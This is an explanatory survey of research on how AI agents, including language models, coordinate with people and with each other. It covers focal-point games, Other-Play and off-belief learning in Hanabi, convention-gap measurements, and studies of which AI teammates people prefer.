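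Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by pooling answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. With the instruction to coordinate, adding the model's answers lowered the human index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the drops were 0.09 and 0.49. The drops were probably larger for pairs of one person and one model, since about half the pairs in a mixed pool are two people or two runs of the model. The main analysis used models released by 2025, so newer ones may coordinate better with people.

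### The Bargaining Table

So far neither player has had any stake in which option they match on. Even a small stake can stop a focal point from helping them match. In some two-option games that Vincent Crawford and colleagues ran in 2008, payoff differences of two per cent made people match less often than if they had chosen at random.

Aharon and colleagues tested language models on a game of this kind, the Bargaining Table. Two players, Blue and Orange, have squares on a 9 × 9 board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to Blue or Orange. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of the value. Any division of the discs on which they fully agree is an equilibrium, because a player who changes an assignment alone ends up worse off. With *k* discs there are 2ᵏ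 such divisions, and the players may prefer different ones.

On one board, Blue's square is in row 6, column 2, and Orange's is in row 6, column 9. Two discs worth 3 each lie nearer to Blue, and three discs worth 3, 1 and 2 lie nearer to Orange. If both players give each disc to the nearer square, they get 6 points each. If both claim every disc, each loses 2.4. If Blue claims every disc while Orange follows the nearest-square rule, Blue gets 6 for the undisputed discs and loses 1.2 on the others, for a total of 4.8, and Orange loses 1.2.

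The researchers compared GPT-oss with simple strategies by playing each against recorded choices from an earlier experiment with 93 students. These are the total payoffs across the games:

| How Blue plays | Blue | Orange (people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people did | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
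| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

GPT-oss played much like the nearest-square strategy and left its human partners far better off than a greedy player did, even though it would have earned more with them by playing greedily. This is better evidence about goals than any score in a common-payoff game, because here a player earns less by being considerate of its partner. But a player would show the same restraint if it followed the nearest-square rule out of habit, or because it expected a dispute over any other disc.

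Another prompt helps to separate these explanations. When the researchers told GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff, it averaged 27.3 points and its human partners 31.5, compared with 28.5 and 32.0 without that instruction. Its play hardly changed even though the user's stated goal had. The model may still have chosen restraint as the best way to earn points, since it had no information about how much these people would concede. But the result fits a settled way of dividing discs at least as well as it fits concern for the other player.

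### Ten levers without labels

Florida, Saturday night and Grand Central stand out because of what people already know about them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how agents could match without such knowledge. In their lever game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point and nothing distinguishes one lever from another, the strangers can only choose at random, and they average 0.1 points.

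Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1. Strangers who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9 every time. That lever would be the better choice even if it were worth only 0.12, because it is the only one they can both single out.

Self-play never finds this solution. One agent may learn to choose the fourth of the nine levers that pay 1, for example, while another, trained separately in the same way, may settle on the seventh. Each scores 1.0 with a copy of itself, but the two score 0 when paired with each other.

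Other-Play changes what the agents try to maximise during training. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two players' policies, and *J*(π₁, π₂) for their expected score. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest *J*. Other-Play uses the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabelling its situations, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. If Φ is the set of these relabellings, Other-Play looks for the pair that maximises

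*J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), averaged over every φ in Φ.

Here φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, Φ contains every way of shuffling the nine equal levers. If both policies choose the fourth lever, a random shuffle makes the second player's choice equally likely to be any of the nine, so the average score is 1/9. No shuffle moves the odd lever, because it is the only one that pays 0.9. A pair that chooses it therefore still scores 0.9.

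Hu and colleagues trained agents this way by giving each one its own random relabelling of the game in every episode, so that a habit tied to one label rarely helped. In the lever game, separately trained Other-Play agents all chose the odd lever and scored 0.9 together. The researchers also applied the method to Hanabi, with AI and human partners.

Like team reasoning, Other-Play looks for the best rule both players could follow without having met. But people may not reason this way about levers. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) gave people games with two interchangeable solutions and a third, unique one that was the best choice for a team. Participants were less inclined to reason as a team when either interchangeable solution would have paid both players more than the unique one, as the levers that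 pay 1 would.

### When the method leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play for a form of zero-shot coordination in which several designers agree on a learning method, but not on names for the moves or situations in the game. Each designer trains an agent alone, and the agents then play together once. Hu and colleagues argued that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better than to use it too, and that no other shared method would score higher.

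*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) turns this description into a formal game played by the designers. Each designer receives the same problem under a different random labelling and applies a learning method that produces a policy for every role. The designer keeps only the policy for their own agent. The game then translates these policies back into a common set of labels, pairs them, and gives every designer the team's expected score. The task is to find the learning method that would earn the highest average score if every designer used it.

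By this standard, Other-Play can fail. In a two-round lever game, players each choose one of two levers, gaining 1 if they match and losing 1 if they don't. They have to choose at random in the first round, and then each sees what the other chose. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they didn't, they have to choose at random again. Either plan earns an average of 0 in the first round and 1 in the second if they matched in the first, for an average total of ½.

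The two plans score equally under Other-Play, so separate training runs may produce different ones. A player who repeats and a player who switches will always fail to match in the round after a match, and they average −½. If training produced each plan half the time, two strangers would average 0, no better than if they had tossed coins throughout. The original argument for Other-Play depended on there always being a single best policy.

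Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaking function, which gives every policy a number that does not depend on labels. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest number. The researchers computed the numbers with a randomly weighted neural network, and all the designers had to use the same one. They proved that a suitable version of this method is optimal in their formal game, and in experiments the separately trained agents came close to the best possible score.

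They then argued that this success exposed a fault in the formal game. Zero-shot coordination was supposed to prevent agents from relying on arbitrary prior agreements, but by sharing a random network, the designers have agreed on how to break ties instead of which lever to pull. A natural preference for simplicity might justify repeating over switching, but then the designers depend on all finding the same plan simple, which is again a focal point.

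Some games offer no sensible way to break a tie. In another example, the best policies under Other-Play have one particular player switch levers after a mismatch while the other stays put. The choice of player seems arbitrary, and Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both to randomise, but a method that made them randomise would score lower in the formal game. They proposed letting designers share general ideas about learning but not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Off-belief learning, a later method used in Hanabi, avoids many such ties by limiting what agents infer from one another's moves.

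### Changing the partner or the goal

The changed-convention check is easy to apply to these games, and players who want the same thing often fail it. An Other-Play agent does well with other Other-Play agents but scores 0 with a self-play agent, which never chooses the odd lever. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained for ad hoc teamwork with self-play partners would learn to choose among the nine levers that pay 1. If an agent does not know which kind of partner it will meet, choosing the odd lever is better only when more than about 11 per cent of partners use Other-Play. That share depends on how other designers train their agents, not on what the partners want.

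The changed-goal check is harder to apply. Suppose two players facing the prize question would much rather have champagne, but each still expects everybody else to choose money. Both choose money and receive the full score for coordination. As with Lewis's three meeting places, the match doesn't show what either of them wanted.

In the one-round lever game, a partner cannot show a new wish because both players choose at once and then the game ends. In the two-round version, a partner's first choice could be a hint that it wants a particular lever. An agent trained to repeat its choice after a match and choose at random after a mismatch will ignore the hint. Even an agent that followed it would give nothing up, since both levers give the same reward. Neither version is therefore a useful changed-goal check. Success in these games does show that the players share a sense of what stands out,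 or a rule for breaking ties.

### Does salience reveal what people care about?

Someone might reply that predicting what people find salient requires knowing something about what they care about. A model that predicts people will settle on Saturday night presumably has some information about work and leisure. The culture prompt supports this reply, since the models' answers fitted better with people's when the prompt told the models to consider what their partner would like. The reply works best where people coordinate by predicting one another's picks, as they seem to have done with Paris.

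It works less well elsewhere. Lever-game agents match without any information about people. Mannheim became a focal point although few participants expected others to pick it. The prompt that recommended the most distinctive option led models facing the prize question to favour winning nothing, which stands out as the only option without a reward.

Even when a focal point reflects a common preference, it can be a poor guide to what an individual wants. When people answering the prize question tried to match, two of them had an 87 per cent chance of agreeing (a normalised index of 4.33). When they picked for themselves, the chance was only 29 per cent (an index of 1.46), so no prize can have attracted much more than half of the pickers. If the picks reflect what people wanted, a helper that gave everyone the focal prize would have disappointed roughly half of them or more, despite an excellent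 record at matching.

The search-and-rescue test by Aharon and colleagues also suggests that salience is an uneven guide to individual behaviour. For each of 65 real incidents, models used a map to predict where rescuers had found a missing hiker. Prompts that drew attention to salient places reduced the average error by at most 11 metres. In the 36 incidents where another model judged that the hiker had ended up somewhere salient, the best prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. That judgement required knowing where the hiker was, so a rescuer could not have used it to decide when to trust the prompt.

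The "guess" instruction comes closest to testing knowledge of a partner's wishes, because the correct answer is another person's own pick. A stronger version would give the agent evidence about a particular person, such as their earlier choices, and compare its guesses with those of an agent that always names the most popular option. An agent that did better would know something about that person's preferences. To find out whether it would also give up points to act on those preferences, the test would have to offer it more points for a prize other than the one the person wanted.

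## Hanabi: what agents share when they score well

A lever game ends after one or two choices. A two-player game of Hanabi between experienced players lasts about 65 turns, and on many of them a player has to work out what a partner meant. The players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and each stack must run in order from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. In games with two or three players, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see every hand except their own.

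On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- *Give a hint.* This costs one of eight shared tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in a partner's hand that matches it. At least one card must match.
- *Discard a card.* This recovers a token.
- *Play a card.* If it is the next card its stack needs, it stays on the table. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

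The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the official rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0, though some researchers let it keep its points. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams use each hint to convey more than its literal meaning.

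### A hint about one green card

Suppose nobody has played a card yet, and Ann tells Ben that his second card is green. Ben can see that Ann holds no green cards. As far as the rules go, his card is equally likely to be any of the ten green cards in the deck. Only the three 1s can start the green stack, so if he plays the card, he has a 7 in 10 chance of losing a life.

Ben may also ask why Ann used a token on this card. If they name a colour only when the card is playable, it must be a green 1, and he can play it at once. The rules guarantee that the card is green, and grounded play relies only on such guarantees. The convention adds that the card is playable. Another pair might use the same hint to mean "keep this card safe". If Ann meant that and Ben played the card, they would probably lose a life, even though both want the same 25 points.

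A hint can even give information about a card it does not mention. Suppose there are three players, the white stack has reached 1 and the other stacks are empty. Ann tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which does not fit yet, but Cara will probably take it for the white 2 and play it. Ben moves before Cara and can foresee this mistake. He reasons that Ann must have foreseen it too, so her hint makes sense only if he holds the red 1 himself, in a position they can both predict, such as his newest card. He plays that card with no other information about it, and Cara's red 2 then fits. Players call this a finesse, and it gets two cards played for one token.

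### Separately trained partners in 2019

Bard and colleagues trained agents by self-play and paired the best of them with one another. In two-player games, each agent averaged 20 points or more with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored close to 0 with every partner except their own copy.

The agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to show that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to show which card its partner should play. So they failed the changed-convention check, much like strangers with different perfect codes in the signalling game. The penalty in Hanabi is harsher, because a team that misreads three hints can lose every point it has earned. Partners can therefore score near 0 even if they have something in common.

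Bard and colleagues recommended that future tests let an agent study ten games its new partners had played with each other, to learn their habits. The agents they tested could not use such games.

### Off-belief learning, level by level

Self-play produces private codes because one agent learns what its partner's moves reveal while the partner learns to make them reveal more, and each kind of learning reinforces the other. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to break this feedback loop. During training, an agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy from then on.

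Training at level 1 works as follows:

1. The designers start with a player, π₀, that moves at random. Its hints are true, but its choice of hint says nothing about its intentions.
2. They train a model to estimate the hidden cards as if π₀ had made all the earlier moves. After Ann's hint, this model would give each of the ten green cards the same probability.
3. To evaluate a move, the training program draws a possible hand from this estimate. It then simulates the move and the partner's reply under the policy now being learned, π₁.
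4. The program uses the simulated result to improve π₁, and repeats the process until the policy settles.

In general, the value of action *a* to a level-*k* player who has seen history *h* is

*Q*ₖ(*a* | *h*) is the expected future score if the hidden cards follow the beliefs that πₖ₋₁ would justify, the player takes *a*, and everyone then follows πₖ.

The player chooses *a* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*ₖ(*a* | *h*)/*T*). When *T* is small, it nearly always chooses the best action. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and any *T* above 0, only one policy satisfies these conditions. Agents trained separately should therefore play alike, apart from errors in training.

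A small game shows why the method treats the past and the future differently. Ann sees either a cat or a dog, and Ben has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Ann can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Ben sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Ben can also decline to guess, which earns half a point. Self-play agents learn to use the light, but about half of them use it for the cat and half for the dog, so agents trained separately score either 10 or −10 together. A level-1 agent doesn't expect Ben to infer anything from the light, but it expects him to guess sensibly once he has seen the animal, so it removes the barrier and the pair scores 5 every time. An agent that expected Ben to act at random in future as well would take the 1 point.

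For level 2, the designers repeat the training with level 1 in place of the random player. Level-1 players tend to give hints about useful cards, so a level-2 player who is told that a card is green can infer that the card is more likely than usual to be playable. Level 3 then interprets moves as if level 2 had made them, and so on. The players use conventions again, but each level derives them from the level below instead of from accidents of training.

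These are average two-player scores from 2021. The last column shows results with a program that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate people's moves on a gaming website.

| | With itself | With separately trained agents of the same kind | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play (an earlier method)** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| **Other-Play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
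| **Off-belief learning, level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 result is a useful baseline for every other Hanabi score. Players who take hints literally, and expect their partners to do the same, can reach almost 21 points. A team that scores 21 may therefore share very little beyond the rules and an expectation of sensible play.

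Off-belief learning doesn't solve every coordination problem. If both players move at once and the game then ends, as in the one-round lever game, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one player as moving first in secret, but the choice of player can affect the result. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that an agent that reads the whole history as random moves ignores any convention its partner has started to establish during the game.

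### The convention gap

A score does not show how far a team relies on conventions. In September 2026, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a way to measure this from the cards people and agents choose to play. For each card played, a program calculates the exact probability of failure from the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual one:

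gap = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ − (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of plays, *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability that play *i* fails, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it does fail and 0 otherwise. Ben's green card has a *p* of 0.7. If players made ten such plays and only one failed, the gap would be 70 − 10 = 60 percentage points.

The calculation takes more counting later in a game. Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 are playable. If eight cards that match the hints are still unaccounted for, and three of them are playable (one red 2 and both blue 4s), the play fails with probability 5/8.

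Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap therefore means that the partner's choices revealed more than their literal content.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) used the gap to compare people with agents trained by off-belief learning. The human data came from 425 two-player games on hanab.live. The table combines the paper's results with the failure rates from the September study.

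| | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 | 18.52 |
| **Level 1** | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 | 21.09 |
| **Level 5** | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 | 24.16 |

The gap rises when players take risks that the literal information does not justify and those risks usually succeed. It does not measure skill, since people had the largest gap and the lowest score.

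Most of level 5's gap comes from hints like the one Ann gave Ben. In 40 per cent of its plays, a partner had just named the card's colour. Going by literal information alone, 41.1 per cent of those plays should have failed, but only 0.8 per cent did. Level 5 has in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this". At level 1, the gap for the same kind of play was 1 point.

People rely much more than level 5 on indirect hints, such as those in a finesse. When people played a card just after a colour hint had touched a different one, their gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5. In the clearest cases, no hint had touched the card they played. Based on the literal information, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but 5.7 per cent did. Plays after indirect hints made up about 4 per cent of people's plays and about half a per cent of level 5's.

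Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning itself may be the reason. Each level interprets a hint as the level below would have meant it, and a player who takes hints literally has no reason to hint at one card to get another played. The human players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, including the finesse, so their results may not apply to people who play casually.

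#### Blocking a convention

To measure how much the conventions helped, Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from using them. Whenever an agent was about to make a certain kind of play, the program made it take its next-best move instead. Blocking any common play hurts performance somewhat, so for comparison they also blocked plays at random equally often.

When the researchers stopped both agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. But the agents often played the card a turn later instead. When they banned the agents from playing any card for which hints had revealed only the colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

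They then blocked the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Blocking even the largest contributor alone lowered it by only 0.39, compared with 0.27 for random blocking at the same frequency. The agents seem to have several ways to pass on the same information, so a large gap in one situation doesn't mean that the team depends on that situation. The drops might also be smaller if the agents could retrain after losing a convention.

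Fukushima and Puphal call conventions an interpretation of the gap, not its definition. A partner who tends to hint about playable cards will also produce a positive gap, even if the two players have not settled on a code. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel out, so partners may have conveyed extra information even when the total is near zero. In the human games, chat or the time a partner took to move may have supplied information that the calculation leaves out.

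#### Mixing levels

Fukushima and Puphal also tested the effect of changed conventions by pairing agents from different levels. Level 1 averaged 21.09 with a copy of itself but only 19.33 with level 5, a much stronger player. Level 5 still treated level 1's colour hints as instructions to play. After such hints, 13.3 per cent of its plays failed, compared with about 1 per cent with a level 5 partner.

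Levels 2 to 5 worked together far better. Level 2 agents playing with level 5 agents averaged 22.84 across 25 pairings of separately trained agents, close to what level 2 scores with itself. That fits the idea that each of these levels adds to the conventions of the one below without replacing them.

How often people's plays fail also depends on their partners. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games, first published in 2017, in which people played with one of three programs. Two of the programs chose hints to prompt particular actions, and 14.4 and 17.6 per cent of people's plays failed with these partners. The third gave informative hints without taking the person's likely response into account, and 34.4 per cent failed. Judged by literal information alone, people took similar risks with all three. The difference persisted among people who had played with more than one of the programs,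 so it came from how well the partners understood each other's moves rather than from a change in their goals.

### Proxies from a single community

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies for Hanabi. They started with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, in which all players followed the conventions of the H-group, the community that teaches the finesse.

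The researchers first trained programs to imitate the players' moves. These programs copied people well in familiar situations but lost all their lives in many games, including most three-player games. The researchers then improved them through self-play, penalising them for straying too far from the imitation. The final proxies predicted a person's exact move 63 per cent of the time in two-player games and about 44 per cent in three-player games. Outside researchers can test an agent with the proxies through a website but cannot download them, which makes it harder to train agents specifically for the test.

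These were the average scores with the proxies in 2025:

| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| **Human proxies with one another** | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 21.04 | not tested |
| **Agent trained with an imitation of people** | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| **Other-Play** | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| **Self-play** | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described** | 9.91 | 14.62 |
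| **DeepSeek-R1, without the description** | 5.43 | 14.38 |

Off-belief learning came close to the proxies' own score without using any human games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, did much worse in two-player games, but a description of the H-group conventions nearly doubled its average score. The description explained how the model's partner interpreted hints. It didn't change the model's goal, since both players were already trying to score as many points as possible.

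In three-player games, the same kind of description raised the average by only 0.24 points. DeepSeek-R1 played 100 games in each condition, while the other agents played 1,000. If most of its games ended near either 0 or 20, each average would have a standard error of about one point, so the three-player difference could easily be chance. The two-player improvement is probably too large to be chance. Dizdarević and colleagues do not explain why the description helped in one setting and not the other. Perhaps the three-player proxies, which predict people's moves less accurately, follow the published conventions less closely.

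A high score on this benchmark shows that an agent can work with players from one community. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that players combine the H-group system's techniques in different ways, so the proxies represent a variety of styles. This is a fair point about variety within the community, but people who learned Hanabi at home may use other conventions, and testing with the proxies cannot show how well an agent would play with those people.

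### Language models in 2026

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best, which included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Most of the models that reason at length before answering did better when the prompt listed the possible identities of each card and gave advice on strategy, while most of the others did worse. When the strongest models had to keep track themselves of what each player knew, o3's score fell by about 1.2 points and o4-mini's by about 3.7.

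The researchers also tried mixed teams. When models kept their own notes, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Scores did not collapse as they had in 2019, perhaps because language models have read many of the same things about how people play. But the test involved only one pair of models, and the researchers let teams keep their points after losing their last life. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games under that rule, with a copy of itself as its partner. The much lower 5.43 in the 2025 challenge came with unfamiliar partners and a score of 0 for failed games, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

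Hayler and colleagues found more serious clashes when they gave language models the game with the cat, the dog and the light. In one match, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 decided that the natural reading was "dog". Models told to avoid arbitrary conventions consistently chose to remove the barrier, as level-1 agents do. In a small version of Hanabi, most failures also came from mismatched assumptions. In one common failure, the player receiving a hint assumed that every card the hint identified was worth playing, but the player giving the hint had not followed that rule.

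By late November 2026, newer models scored considerably higher, though with a different set-up. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Hanabi. Each model had up to two hours to test and revise its program by self-play, and the finished program then played without the model's help. Paired with copies of themselves, the programs averaged between 18.6 and 21.9 points in two-player games.

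The researchers then paired the programs with human proxies from Dizdarević and colleagues and with the Will-Hanabi bot, both of which use H-group conventions. Members of the Hanabi community wrote the bot, which follows the first tier of the conventions as fixed rules. In some runs, the language models received a description of those rules before writing their programs.

| Author of the program | Human proxies: no description | Human proxies: description | Will-Hanabi bot: no description | Will-Hanabi bot: description |
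|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 15.53 | 16.92 | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 18.60 | 17.75 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 17.02 | 17.87 | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 19.34 | 18.17 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

With the Will-Hanabi bot, the description raised every model's score by at least 5 points. Because the task, the partner and the goal stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the models had been losing points by interpreting hints differently from the bot. With the human proxies, the description made little difference and lowered two of the four scores. The proxies take a partner's earlier moves into account and may handle unusual play better.

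The contrast between these partners is even clearer for off-belief learning, which at level 4 averaged 19.70 with the human proxies and 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot in the same tests. An agent that did well in the 2025 challenge could therefore fail badly with a partner from the same convention tradition. Anyone who reports that an agent "coordinates with people" in Hanabi should specify which people, or which imitation of people, it played with.

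Even without the description, three of the four language models scored above 12 with the bot. All four already knew most of the H-group rules. When Chirra and colleagues tested them, the models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the marks for recalling the rules, but only 42 to 75 per cent for applying them to example situations.

The best results came from a neural network that Chirra and colleagues trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves that a language model's program would have made. The version guided by GPT-6 Astra's program averaged 21.75 with the human proxies and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which averages only 21.05 with a copy of itself.

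### A partner who wants a perfect game

Hanabi players have to infer a lot about their partners' knowledge and intentions. Ben needs to work out what Ann knows, what she thinks he knows and why she chose that hint. An agent that makes these inferences well has a skill that any helper needs. But as in Cogs vs Clips, all players share one score, so an agent never has to learn a partner's separate goal, and none of these studies carries out the changed-goal check. The large improvements came from better agreement about what moves mean.

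Outside the laboratory, Hanabi players do not all have the same goal. Bard and colleagues noticed that people online often abandon a game once a perfect 25 is out of reach. These players care about perfect games rather than average scores, and the two goals can favour different partners. In 2019, two hand-written programs had similar averages in two-player games with copies of themselves, 22.99 for SmartBot and 22.56 for FireFlower. FireFlower, which its creator designed to win perfect games, achieved them 52.6 per cent of the time, compared with 29.6 per cent for SmartBot. A player who wants perfect games should therefore prefer FireFlower, despite its lower average.

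Which teams did better also depends on how heavily failed games are penalized. Fukushima and colleagues compared mixed teams, in which people played with the three programs, to all-program teams. When losing the third life meant a score of 0, the mixed teams averaged 7.2 points and the all-program teams 10.7. When teams kept their points after losing the third life, the averages were 12.1 and 11.7.

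A changed-goal check could use a partner that prefers perfect games. The partner would keep its usual conventions but aim only for a score of 25, and would tell the agent so or let it watch a few abandoned games. The test would need at least three players, because in games of that size SmartBot gets perfect scores more often when it risks lives on uncertain plays, but its average score falls. With two players, the same risks improve both results, so an agent that aimed only for a high average would take them anyway. With three or more, an agent trained for a high average would have to give up some of its own expected score to help its partner reach 25.

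## Hanabi with human partners: scores and preferences

People may want more from a partner than a high average score or a perfect game. Researchers can't learn what else people want from a human proxy, because it imitates people's moves but not their opinions of a teammate. They have to let people play with the agents and then ask those people about their partners.

### Twenty members of a board game club

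In the 2020 Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues tested agents with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, in random order and without any information about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that a lucky shuffle would not favour either agent.

The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and the self-play agent 9.15, under a rule that let teams keep their points after losing their last life. Teams lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with Other-Play and 85 per cent with self-play. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3.

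This experiment tested how well the agents played with real people, whose conventions differed from their own. The Other-Play agent did much better, though it still scored about 8 points lower with people than with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues recorded only scores, so we don't know which agent the club members would have chosen to play with again.

### Higher scores with the less popular partner

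A year later, Siu, Peña and colleagues studied preferences as well as scores in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, the hand-written program that scores so well with copies of itself, and expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

The 29 participants each played a practice game and then three games with each agent. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which agent they were playing with. After every game, participants rated twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent". At the end they compared the two agents directly.

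The agents' scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71). With so few participants, that does not establish that the agents were equally good, but it gives no sign that Other-Play did worse. Yet people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and considered it more reliable, a better player and better informed about the game. Only the question about mental effort produced no clear preference, and comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

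Some participants preferred SmartBot despite scoring far more with Other-Play. These four players' totals are out of a possible 75:

| Participant | Three games with Other-Play | Three games with SmartBot | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |
| **19** | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |
| **20** | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |
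| **2** | 68 | 54 | SmartBot, one step below the maximum |

The 10 participants who rated themselves as less experienced gave the two agents similar ratings. The 19 more experienced players rated SmartBot about as highly as the less experienced players did, but rated Other-Play much lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes much of that knowledge useless. They cite the finding that experience was significantly correlated with score in SmartBot games (*r* = 0.25) but not in Other-Play games (*r* = 0.19). Those correlations are too similar to be strong evidence, and the agents' habits support the explanation better. Other-Play training removes many private codes but not all of them; Hu and colleagues found that one agent trained this way used every colour hint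 to mean "play your fifth card". The training also assumes a partner prepared for zero-shot coordination, whereas people who play Hanabi regularly tend to agree on conventions beforehand and review their games afterwards.

Ross Allen, one of the researchers, warned in MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* that if the field ignores preferences, "we won't create AI that humans actually want to use".

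### Eight agents and 241 people

The 2021 study tested only one learned agent, so it does not show that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used eight agents and 241 participants, who again did not know which agent they were playing with. The agents included SmartBot, Other-Play, several trained by off-belief learning, and one that moved at random.

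The researchers first measured the agents without human players, using the agents' scores and methods from information theory and game theory. They then had people play with the agents and rate the teamwork from 0 to 35, and looked for measures that predicted the ratings.

The score that a person and an agent achieved together predicted the rating only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, here about 12 per cent. Even that figure depends heavily on the random agent, because a partner that moves at random leads to both low scores and poor ratings. Including it strengthens the correlation but does not help anyone choose between competent agents. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.20, or about 4 per cent of the variation.

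Hu and colleagues recommended cross-play, in which an agent plays with unrelated agents, as an easy way to judge whether a training method might work with people. They reasoned that agents that cannot play with one another are unlikely to play well with humans. But in the 2025 study, cross-play scores also did not significantly predict people's ratings once the researchers removed the random agent. Only seven agents remained, so the result may not extend to very different ones. It is still a reason not to treat a good cross-play score as a sign that people will enjoy playing with an agent.

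Participants gave much lower ratings to agents that made more moves that looked plainly wrong. Siu and colleagues counted dominated moves, such as throwing away a card that the player should know is playable, or losing a life on a card that clearly does not fit. They also let participants click to mark a move as questionable. The relationship with ratings is a correlation, so the bad moves may not be the whole cause, but it fits the complaint from 2021 about an agent that threw away what its partner had just described.

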